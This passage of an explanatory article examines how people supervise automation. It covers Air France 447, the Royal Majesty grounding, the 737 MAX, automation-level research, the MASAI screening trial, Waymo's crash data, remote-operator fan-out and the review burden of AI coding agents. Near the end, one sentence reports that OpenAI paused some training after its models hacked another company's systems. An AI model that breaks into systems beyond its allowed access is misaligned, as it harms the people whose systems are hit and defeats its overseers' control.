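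Information also failed to pass between the pilots. Each has a sidestick, and one pilot can't easily see what the other is doing with his, especially at night. The left-seat pilot worked out from the instruments that they were climbing and said so, but neither told the other what height or nose angle he was aiming for. The captain missed the climb, and when he came back, the altitude was close to what it had been when he left. His colleagues could only tell him that they had lost control and tried everything.

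The flight director may have made the wrong action look right. Its bars vanished and reappeared several times, and just before the stall warning they came back in a different mode, set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. BEA thinks the pilot may have followed them, but this is an inference because the recorders did not store the bars' position.

The stall warning was worse, because the software treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silences the warning when the measured speed is below 60 knots. The stall was so deep that this happened repeatedly. When the pilot pushed the nose down, as he should have, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

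The pilots needed to do very little at first. Even in alternate law, the aircraft more or less holds its altitude by itself, and the pilot mainly has to keep the wings level. But neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, and their practice with unreliable airspeed readings had included none of the fault messages that appeared that night.

### *Royal Majesty*: a position nobody had measured

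The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. Half an hour later, the navigator compared the ship's GPS position with the one from Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land instead of satellites. The two positions were within about a mile of each other. About twenty minutes later, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose.

The receiver chirped briefly, displayed "DR" in small type, and began to estimate the ship's position by dead reckoning, the same calculation that the SAGE computers used for aircraft. It took the ship's velocity from the compass and speed log, and did not account for wind or current. Over about the next 33 hours, wind and current carried the ship 17 nautical miles off its track, or about half a mile every hour.

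On the evening of 10 June, the officers had six sources of information about where they were:

| Source | What it indicated | Where this came from |
|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver | On track | Compass and speed log |
| Autopilot | On track | GPS receiver, checked against its own estimate from the same compass and log |
| Hourly positions on the chart | On track | GPS receiver |
| Map on the radar screen | On track, with a radar target where the first buoy should be | GPS receiver for the map; radar for the target |
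| Loran-C | An independent position | Radio stations on land |
| Lookouts | Lights where there should have been open sea | Eyesight |

The first four appeared to agree, but they all repeated one estimate. An alarm would have sounded if the two positions the autopilot compared had drifted apart, but they couldn't because both calculations used the same compass and log.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident, and its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes how the officers missed the remaining evidence. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target roughly when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it as the ship passed. When the master telephoned to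 ask about the buoy, the chief officer said the ship had passed it and he had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he hadn't seen it, and the master did not ask.

The second officer took over at 20:00. Around half past, the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. He acknowledged both reports but did nothing. The master came to the bridge soon afterwards, checked the chart and the radar map, and left without anyone mentioning the lights. At 21:45 the master called to ask about the second buoy, and the second officer said he had seen it, although he had not. He later testified that the GPS showed the ship on track and that he supposed the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. At about 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

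The chief officer testified that he compared the Loran-C position with the GPS position at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them only a mile apart. If the GPS error had grown steadily, the difference should have been about 14 miles by then, and Loran-C gave the ship's position correctly after the grounding. He either misread it, misremembered, or never made the comparison. The second officer said that he didn't use Loran-C to check the GPS.

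The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, deficient design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. Lützhöft and Dekker, who retold the voyage from the crew's point of view, argue that automation can delay both the consequences of an error and the chance to detect it. The loose cable fits this argument well, because the positions on the chart formed a neat row even though each was half a mile further off than the last. If the crew had plotted three bearings by hand, the lines would have failed to meet at the first fix within sight of land.

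### The 737 MAX: software acts on a false reading

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up under some conditions. It added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. If the angle of attack was too high while a pilot flew by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds.

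The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. On three known flights, the left sensor read far too high.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left reading too high by | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Crew's response | Used the wheel switches, then cut the power to the stabiliser motor | Used the wheel switches against more than 20 movements in six minutes | Used the wheel switches, cut the power, then apparently restored it |
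| Result | Landed | All 189 on board died | All 157 on board died |

The false reading also affected other instruments. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and his displays showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's, which indicated a normal climb. Meanwhile, the tail stabiliser was forcing the nose down. The first officer of Lion Air 610 asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed, a sensible way to check the instruments against a source outside the cockpit. But air traffic control could not tell him why the stabiliser was moving, and Boeing's manual for pilots did not describe MCAS.

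The Lion Air crew that flew the aircraft the day before had used switches to end the trouble. Their captain told an engineer about the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not that the control column had shaken or that the switches had helped. So the next crew took over an aircraft with the same fault and no account of how to deal with it.

When Boeing designed MCAS, it considered what would happen if the software moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, relieve the force on the column at once, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", two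 steps below "catastrophic".

Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore had only one clear problem to deal with, without a shaking control column or disagreeing speeds or altitudes. In the accidents, the crews faced several problems that pointed to different checklists. In a statement reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said, "The crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed." A 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

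After the first crash, the FAA told pilots to cut the power to the stabiliser motor and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew cut it, so they had identified at least part of the problem. By then the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling hard on the column. They tried to turn the stabiliser back by hand but could not, probably because the aircraft was flying so fast. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder captured short stabiliser movements that the pilots could only have made with the power on. MCAS then operated once more. The procedure depended on a crew cutting the power while the aircraft was still manageable.

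### Explaining the accidents by error or by design

In each case, an investigator can correctly point to something a person did wrong. A pilot held the nose up in a stall, an officer reported a buoy he had not seen, and a crew left a motor running when they could have switched it off. A different action could have saved the aircraft or the ship.

BEA looked at earlier cases in which A330s and similar aircraft had lost their speed readings in cruise. Like the pilots of Air France 447, those crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Almost all the crews in the earlier cases who heard the stall warning thought it irrelevant. Replacing the pilots of Air France 447 would not have changed how other crews responded to such failures.

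Equipment design alone doesn't explain why some crews coped with the same failures. The earlier A330 crews ignored the same warning and skipped the same procedure, but they kept the aircraft roughly level. The Lion Air crew of 28 October had the same sensor fault as the crew that crashed the next day, and they landed. Something about these people, their training or their luck made a difference. The Ethiopian investigators' final report, published in 2022, attributed the second crash to MCAS. The NTSB and BEA both objected that it didn't adequately address the crew's actions, including leaving the engines at high thrust.

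Hindsight can also be as unfair to designers as to pilots. Silencing the stall warning below 60 knots is reasonable if aircraft are only that slow on the ground, where the sensor has too little airflow to work, and nobody expected an airliner to slow to that speed in flight.

The two explanations fit different questions. Someone asking why one flight crashed and another didn't should compare the crews. Someone deciding whether a design is acceptable needs an estimate for all crews:

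expected accidents = number of failures × share of crews who mishandle them

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reportedly assumed that one crew in a hundred would have trouble with MCAS, and estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life if nothing changed. Two of the three crews known to have faced the fault crashed. Three flights are too few to give a reliable rate, but they are hard to reconcile with the FAA's assumption.

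Both explanations mostly leave out the organisations in between. Airbus, Air France and the regulators had known for some time that ice could block the probes. They thought the risk was under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. EASA had decided not to require new probes, but Air France was already replacing its own and had finished the first aircraft two days before the accident.

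### What designers have changed

Bainbridge advised that automation should fail in an obvious way. Her advice applies to all three cases, and investigators have repeated it with mixed success. BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for when computers reject the speed readings. According to a note in the NTSB report, the file was closed in February 2019 with the response rated only "partially adequate". Newer Airbus models such as the A350 can detect unreliable speeds and substitute one calculated from the angle of attack. The MAX had an alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors from the start, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display. The alert now works on all MAX aircraft.

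The NTSB also wanted software that would tell pilots which of many alerts to deal with first. Congress took a step toward this in 2020 by requiring modern alerting systems on newly certified airliners. Two years later it exempted the last two versions of the MAX but required other changes in return, including a way to silence a false stall warning.

There has been less progress in displaying trends. On the *Royal Majesty*, a plot of GPS against Loran-C would have shown a gap widening by half a mile an hour. A widening gap is far easier to recognise than an error in a single comparison in mid-ocean, where a mile's difference was normal. For aircraft, BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, but regulators have not made one compulsory. A trend display can also mislead if its data are wrong. On Air France 447, an arrow beside the speed scale indicated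 that the aircraft was accelerating when it was about to stall.

Modes cause trouble when the only sign of a change is a few letters, like "DR" on the ship's receiver or the label for the flight director's new setting. BEA proposed that the flight director's bars stay off until a pilot switches them back on, which would prompt him to check the mode. Similarly, a 2010 EASA directive requires crews to wait until the speeds have been consistent for 30 seconds before they reconnect the autopilot. At sea, standards that the International Maritime Organization adopted in 2007 require integrated navigation systems to check the quality of their data and warn the officer when it is doubtful.

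Comparing independent sources is the lesson designers have adopted most clearly. Those maritime standards call for it where a second source is available. Since November 2020 the FAA has required MCAS to read both sensors and to switch off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than a few degrees. MCAS also operates only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

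The sources have to be independent of one another, however many there are. The ship's autopilot compared two estimates derived from the same inputs, and the A330's three probes were of the same type and iced up together. After the accident, EASA allowed at most one of the three probes to be of the suspect make. Air France soon replaced that one as well, so its aircraft again had three probes from one manufacturer, though these were more resistant.

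Comparing sensors can also cause software to hand control back. When two sensors disagree, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which, so the safe response is usually to switch off and leave the rest to the crew. Losing MCAS matters little, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. But when the A330's computers rejected the speed readings and disconnected the autopilot, the crew urgently needed something to replace what they had lost. The unreliable-airspeed procedure gives a nose angle and a thrust setting that keep the aircraft flying safely without any speed reading, but no message on the screen directed the crew to it.

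## Does more automation make the whole system safer?

The crashes of Air France 447 and the two 737 MAX aircraft show that software failures can be deadly. But accidents alone can't show whether automation has made flying more dangerous, because nobody investigates the flights on which software prevented a mistake. To judge the whole system, an analyst needs to know both how often the software fails and how often operators miss its failures.

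### A simple model

The two quantities combine in one line:

uncaught failures = software failures × share the operator misses

With invented numbers, for every 10,000 operations:

| | Software failures | Share the operator catches | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older software, attentive operator | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Much better software, weaker monitoring | 1 | 30% | 0.7 |
| Somewhat better software, weaker monitoring | 5 | 30% | 3.5 |

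In the second row, the operator catches a much smaller share of failures, but fewer get through because the software fails so rarely. In the third row, the software fails half as often as before, but the system is less safe. With monitoring this weak, the software has to fail fewer than about 2.9 times per 10,000 operations (10 × 0.2 ÷ 0.7) for the change to make the system safer.

The model assumes that failures are independent, meaning that the cause of one failure doesn't cause others or make that failure harder to catch. This assumption didn't hold when ice blocked an A330's speed probes, which affected several instruments at once and confused the crew. The model also counts a failure as caught only if the operator deals with it in time, and it treats all failures as equally severe. If each failure of the better software did five times as much harm as one of the old software's, 0.7 of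 them would do more damage than two of the old ones. Finally, the model leaves out the operator's own mistakes, including new ones that automation makes possible, such as typing a weight in pounds into a field for kilograms.

### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage, or if it took on later stages. Software that recommends an action therefore ranked above software that only analyses data.

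For each experiment, Kendall's tau measured how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by results. Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
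| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but only just significant at best |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse, though four experiments found no effect and two found the opposite |

Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They found no medium level of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks. The trade-off seemed strongest where software went from analysing information to choosing an action, with a tau of −0.90 for performance after a failure. They advised designers concerned about such failures to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

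The evidence for that figure of −0.90 is weaker than it looks. Of the six experiments that compared automation on either side of the boundary between analysis and action, only two measured performance after a failure, and Manzey's own group ran both. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

Rankings also discard the size of an effect. A tau of −0.34 means that people tended to cope worse with a failure when they had had more automation. It doesn't show whether they went from missing 20 per cent of failures to missing 25 or 70, which the model requires as an input. An engineer who fully accepts the lumberjack effect may therefore still not know whether a particular system should have more automation or less.

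### Does it hold in a control room?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that such experiments could predict what happens in complex work. They had earlier agreed with the sociologist Charles Perrow that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than in degree, and they preferred to learn from complex systems directly. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator.

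Crews tested a plant's pressure-relief system using a computerised procedure system with one manual version and three increasingly automated ones. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did no worse than the others. They also did better on the researchers' measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

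Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied with Angelina Sebok in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the software itself fails. In the experiment, a plant valve failed while the procedure software kept working, and working software may well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

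They also criticised the measurements. The awareness test asked operators how important different readings were, which they could answer from general training without knowing, for example, whether a valve was open at that moment. Nobody measured routine performance, so there was nothing to compare with performance after the failure. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. When the researchers asked the operators directly about being out of the loop, their ratings did follow the pattern that the lumberjack effect predicts.

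The objection about the valve seems decisive on the lumberjack effect. But valves do break, and a system that helps operators manage such failures improves safety, a benefit that the laboratory experiments mostly leave out. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis included few studies of real operators and that the question remains open for complex work.

A newer experiment, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), tested how people respond when automation does fail. Participants did a simulated air traffic control task in which software helped to detect conflicts between aircraft. When the software failed to resolve a conflict, people who had worked with less automation stepped in faster. This supports the lumberjack effect but does not settle the dispute about real control rooms.

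### Accident rates of four generations of airliners

Field evidence covers software and operators together, because accidents reflect every failure that got past both. But it is much harder to interpret.

Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations in its accident statistics. By its count, the first, from the 1950s and early 1960s, had roughly three fatal accidents per million flights over its service life. The second, with more capable autopilots, had fewer than one. The third introduced electronic displays and flight management computers and has a rate of around 0.2. The fourth has flight controls that stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits, and its rate is around 0.1.

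These records are observational, and much else changed between the generations. Engines became more reliable, airports installed better landing aids, radar coverage spread, and airlines began training crews to work as teams. Older aircraft also often end up with poorer airlines in countries with weaker regulators. The newest generation still does best when the generations are compared over the same years, which removes some of these differences, but differences between airlines remain. Airbus also has an interest in the result. It introduced the fourth generation's protections on the A320 in 1988, and it counts the Boeing 737-300 and all later 737s, including the MAX, as third generation.

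The figures are strong evidence that flying did not become more dangerous overall as cockpits became more automated. They can't show how much of the improvement came from automation, or whether a less automated aircraft with modern engines and pilot training would be nearly as safe.

### Terrain warnings

Terrain-warning systems are easier to assess because they address one kind of accident, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising it. They also reverse the usual roles, since the pilots fly and the software monitors them, as Fitts's group recommended in 1951. In the model's terms, the failures come from the pilots and the software has to catch them.

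The first ground-proximity warning systems, which US airliners had to carry from the mid-1970s, measured the height above the ground directly below, so they gave little notice of a steep slope ahead. In 1995 an American Airlines 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after its warning began. Automation also helped to cause the accident, because the aircraft's flight computer had turned it towards the wrong radio beacon. Newer systems, which airlines began fitting in 1996, compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn perhaps a minute ahead. US rules required them on existing airliners by 2005.

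In the mid-2000s, safety specialists were still reporting that no airliner with a working terrain warning system of the newer type had flown into terrain. That record is impressive, but it comes from comparing equipped aircraft with unequipped ones. Airlines that bought the system early were probably safer in other ways, and satellite navigation, map displays and better approach procedures arrived over the same years. The record ended in 2010, when an Airbus A321 hit hills near Islamabad and 152 people died. The system had repeatedly warned the crew about the terrain, but a pilot still had to act on the warnings.

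### Breast screening: the MASAI trial

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. In the Swedish national screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a procedure in which AI helped decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

In the procedure described by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that each score covered about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but for the riskier scans they were told to turn on the AI's marks only after reading the images themselves. They were also told to recall women in the riskiest 1 per cent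 unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, before the next screening or within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

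The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers diagnosed later, known as interval cancers, because these include the ones radiologists missed. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This narrowly met the standard the researchers had set beforehand for calling AI "non-inferior", which was to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent.

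Chance could easily produce a difference of this size (p = 0.41), so the data don't establish a reduction. The medical news site ecancer nonetheless reported a 12 per cent reduction, and in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the reduction clinically relevant. The data show that the programme could cut nearly half its readings without a large rise in missed cancers.

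Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, and this difference was significant. It needs careful reading, however:

sensitivity = found at screening ÷ (found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra cancers would probably otherwise have appeared after the two years, or never. Sensitivity rises just as much when screening finds a harmless tumour, which only leads to unnecessary treatment, as when it finds a dangerous one earlier, which helps the patient. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. Another 23 hadn't spread beyond where they began, and about half of those were high-grade. This looks encouraging, but the trial hasn't shown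 that fewer women die.

The trial had other limits. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, and two of them were among the researchers. Miranda Gómez points out that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It lasted 20 months, which is too short to show what happens to a generation of radiologists who learn the job with AI.

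The trial also had a good fallback. When the software failed to process 342 examinations in the AI group, two radiologists read them in the usual way. The programme needed about 1.2 readings per woman with AI, compared with 2.1 without it. If a hospital cut its staff to match the lower workload and the software then stopped for a month, the remaining radiologists would have about 80 per cent more reading to do.

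### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis, although remote staff can help a car that gets stuck. Passengers don't monitor the software, so the operator's share in the model is close to zero while the car is moving. Safety depends almost entirely on how rarely the software fails.

Waymo researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The crash data come from reports that operators must file with the US road-safety regulator, the mileage from the company, and the human figures from police records for similar vehicles and roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbag deployments or suspected serious injuries than the human benchmarks. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were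 96 per cent less frequent, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the human benchmark of 3.77. They had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare, because at the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over the same distance.

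The apparent benefit depends a good deal on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Some correction is fair, since Waymo has to report even minor contact. Without any correction, the overall reduction would be about 74 per cent.

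The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, has also compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the institute found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes among the Waymo cars. This reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reports for injuries, but the two don't conflict because the institute's figure includes less serious crashes. The institute isn't entirely independent of Waymo, which lists the institute's chief research officer among its "safety research partners". Outside researchers also need Waymo's mileage to calculate a crash rate.

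Jang examined the kinds of crash that occur, which doesn't require mileage data. In rear-end collisions above a set severity, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every such crash involves one driver who hits and one who is hit. This approach can't establish whether driverless cars crash less, but its findings are consistent with Waymo's own data, in which rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

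Empty cars complicate injury counts because they have no occupants to hurt. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. In one comparison, people were injured in 66 per cent of the human crashes and 28 per cent of the driverless ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about two-fifths of the gap. Empty trips also add miles. If, hypothetically, half of a fleet's miles were empty, an 82 per cent reduction per mile would be a 64 per cent reduction per mile with a passenger.

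The reports have weaknesses too, because operators write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. An AI model that read the written accounts recognised only 7 of these. Researchers who rely on the accounts alone will adopt the operators' version of events.

Insurance claims offer a partial check and allow a comparison with newer cars that have features such as automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference. Waymo also took part in the claims study.

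This evidence covers only one company's cars, maps, maintenance and choice of streets. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation and test-track results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that, like Waymo's, is SAE level 4. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average rate for human drivers.

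### Why rare failures can get harder as averages improve

A system can become safer on average while its operator catches a smaller share of the failures, even if she loses no skill. Suppose that software fails ten times in 10,000 operations. Eight of the failures are easy to spot, and the operator catches 95 per cent of them. The other two are hard, and she catches 20 per cent of those, so she catches 80 per cent overall. Engineers then eliminate all the easy failures and one of the hard ones. Uncaught failures fall from an average of 2 to 0.8 per 10,000 operations, but her overall catch rate drops to 20 per cent because the failures she was good at catching no longer happen.

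In practice, she probably also gets worse at catching failures. If she handles 1,000 operations a year, she used to see one failure a year and now sees one every ten years. She has fewer chances to learn what a failure looks like and more reason to expect that nothing is wrong. The earlier experiments on monitoring suggest that both matter. But even if she missed every remaining failure, only one in 10,000 operations would go wrong, down from two before.

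Whether a lower average accident rate makes a system acceptably safe depends on how far the effects of the remaining failures spread. A tired driver's mistake usually affects one car, while a faulty software update can reach a whole fleet overnight. The accident rate may stay low for years before such a failure occurs, because it doesn't include risks that haven't yet caused an accident.

An airline can't tell from good accident figures whether its pilots could still cope without the automation. It has to measure that separately, for example by switching off the warnings in a simulator, as Casner's team did, and counting how many crews notice.

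## How many machines can one person supervise?

A driverless taxi's software can send a question to a person in an office who serves many cars at once. Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can serve. They estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without help, and interaction time, which is how long a person then takes to help it.

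fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed this measure, called fan-out, in the early 2000s, and Jacob Crandall worked on it with them. Suppose a delivery vehicle runs for 10 minutes unaided and then needs 30 seconds of help. In those 10 minutes the operator can help 20 other vehicles, so the fan-out is 21. Fan-out is also the inverse of the share of time each vehicle needs help, which here is 30 seconds in every ten and a half minutes, or one twenty-first. This is useful because companies sometimes disclose that share.

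An operator with 21 vehicles has no spare time. Each vehicle would have to stop just as she finished with the previous one, which won't happen in practice, so the formula gives an upper limit, not a sensible staffing level.

### When requests arrive together

In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

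If the delivery vehicles wait 30 seconds on average, the fan-out falls from 21 to 11. If they wait 90 seconds, it falls to six.

Vehicles wait because the operator is busy with another one, because she needs a moment to understand the next vehicle's situation, or because she may not notice that it needs her attention. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of unmanned aircraft, waiting reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can control, by up to 67 per cent. Operators losing track of the situation caused most of the delay. Even with highly automated aircraft that needed a person only for exceptions, the reduction was 36 per cent.

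The wait also depends on the size of the fleet. In a standard queueing model where requests arrive at random and help varies in length but averages 30 seconds, vehicles wait an average of about 95 seconds in a fleet of 21 and about 23 seconds in a fleet of 11. A company therefore has to know how long a vehicle can safely wait before deciding how many vehicles to give each operator. A wait of 95 seconds is too long for a car on a railway crossing, though probably acceptable for a delivery robot on a pavement.

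These averages assume that vehicles need help independently of one another. If all 21 vehicles request help at the same moment, the last one waits ten minutes.

### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, reported in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance for 2 to 4 per cent of their time on the road, and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The simple formula gives a fan-out of 25 to 50, so Cruise assigned each assistant fewer cars than the formula allows. Its assistants would have been busy for 30 to 80 per cent of their time.

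Waymo's remote staff don't normally drive the cars. When the software is unsure, for example about whether a lane is closed, it sends them a question. A worker answers or suggests a path, and the software decides what to do with the suggestion. This reverses the arrangement that worried Woods in 1985, in which a computer proposed solutions and a person filtered them.

In February 2026 Waymo reportedly told a US senator that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per worker. If every car were on the road, the workers could give each one at most about 84 seconds of help an hour. Some cars are always charging or parked, so the real limit is a little higher.

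On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the software sometimes asked a remote worker for confirmation first. Waymo acknowledged that a surge of these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion. It suspended the service that evening.

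Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 70 workers each take 15 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 280 a minute. If 400 requests arrive every minute (an invented figure), the backlog grows by 120 a minute. After ten minutes, a car that sends a new request waits more than four minutes for an answer.

The power cut broke the assumption that requests are unrelated. Waymo could have hired enough people for such a day, but most of them would have had little to do on other days. Instead, the company announced that it would give its software information about outages so that the cars could proceed more decisively. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when the service was new, and they had become a bottleneck as the fleet grew. Removing some of them should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check in the unusual conditions where one might be useful.

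### AI agents and the cost of checking their work

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and testing software. Their neglect time is growing. Anthropic found that the longest runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

Longer runs don't necessarily let one person supervise more agents, because a longer run produces more to check. If ten minutes of an agent's work take two minutes to review, one person can supervise six agents, and the number is the same if an hour's work takes 12 minutes to review. It rises only if people review faster or review a smaller share of the work.

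Anthropic's staff have run into this limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

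Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports, from the same study, that the agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person. A taxi service could not work with that much waiting, but an idle agent costs little, so an employee can sensibly start more agents than she can attend to at once. An agent that acts without waiting for a person is a greater danger. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

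The limit on attention also caps how much the agents speed up the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, and that the company calls this a case of Amdahl's law. Under this law, the part of a job that has not been sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If writing code takes 80 per cent of a project's time and reviewing it takes 20, writing the code instantly would make the project only five times faster.

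The fan-out formula also leaves out the dependencies between agents. One agent's output is often another's input. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of earlier research, points out that errors can grow as they pass along such a chain and become hard to trace. An operator who inspects agents one at a time may find nothing obviously wrong with any of them.

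### What "leading" 26 per cent of the work means

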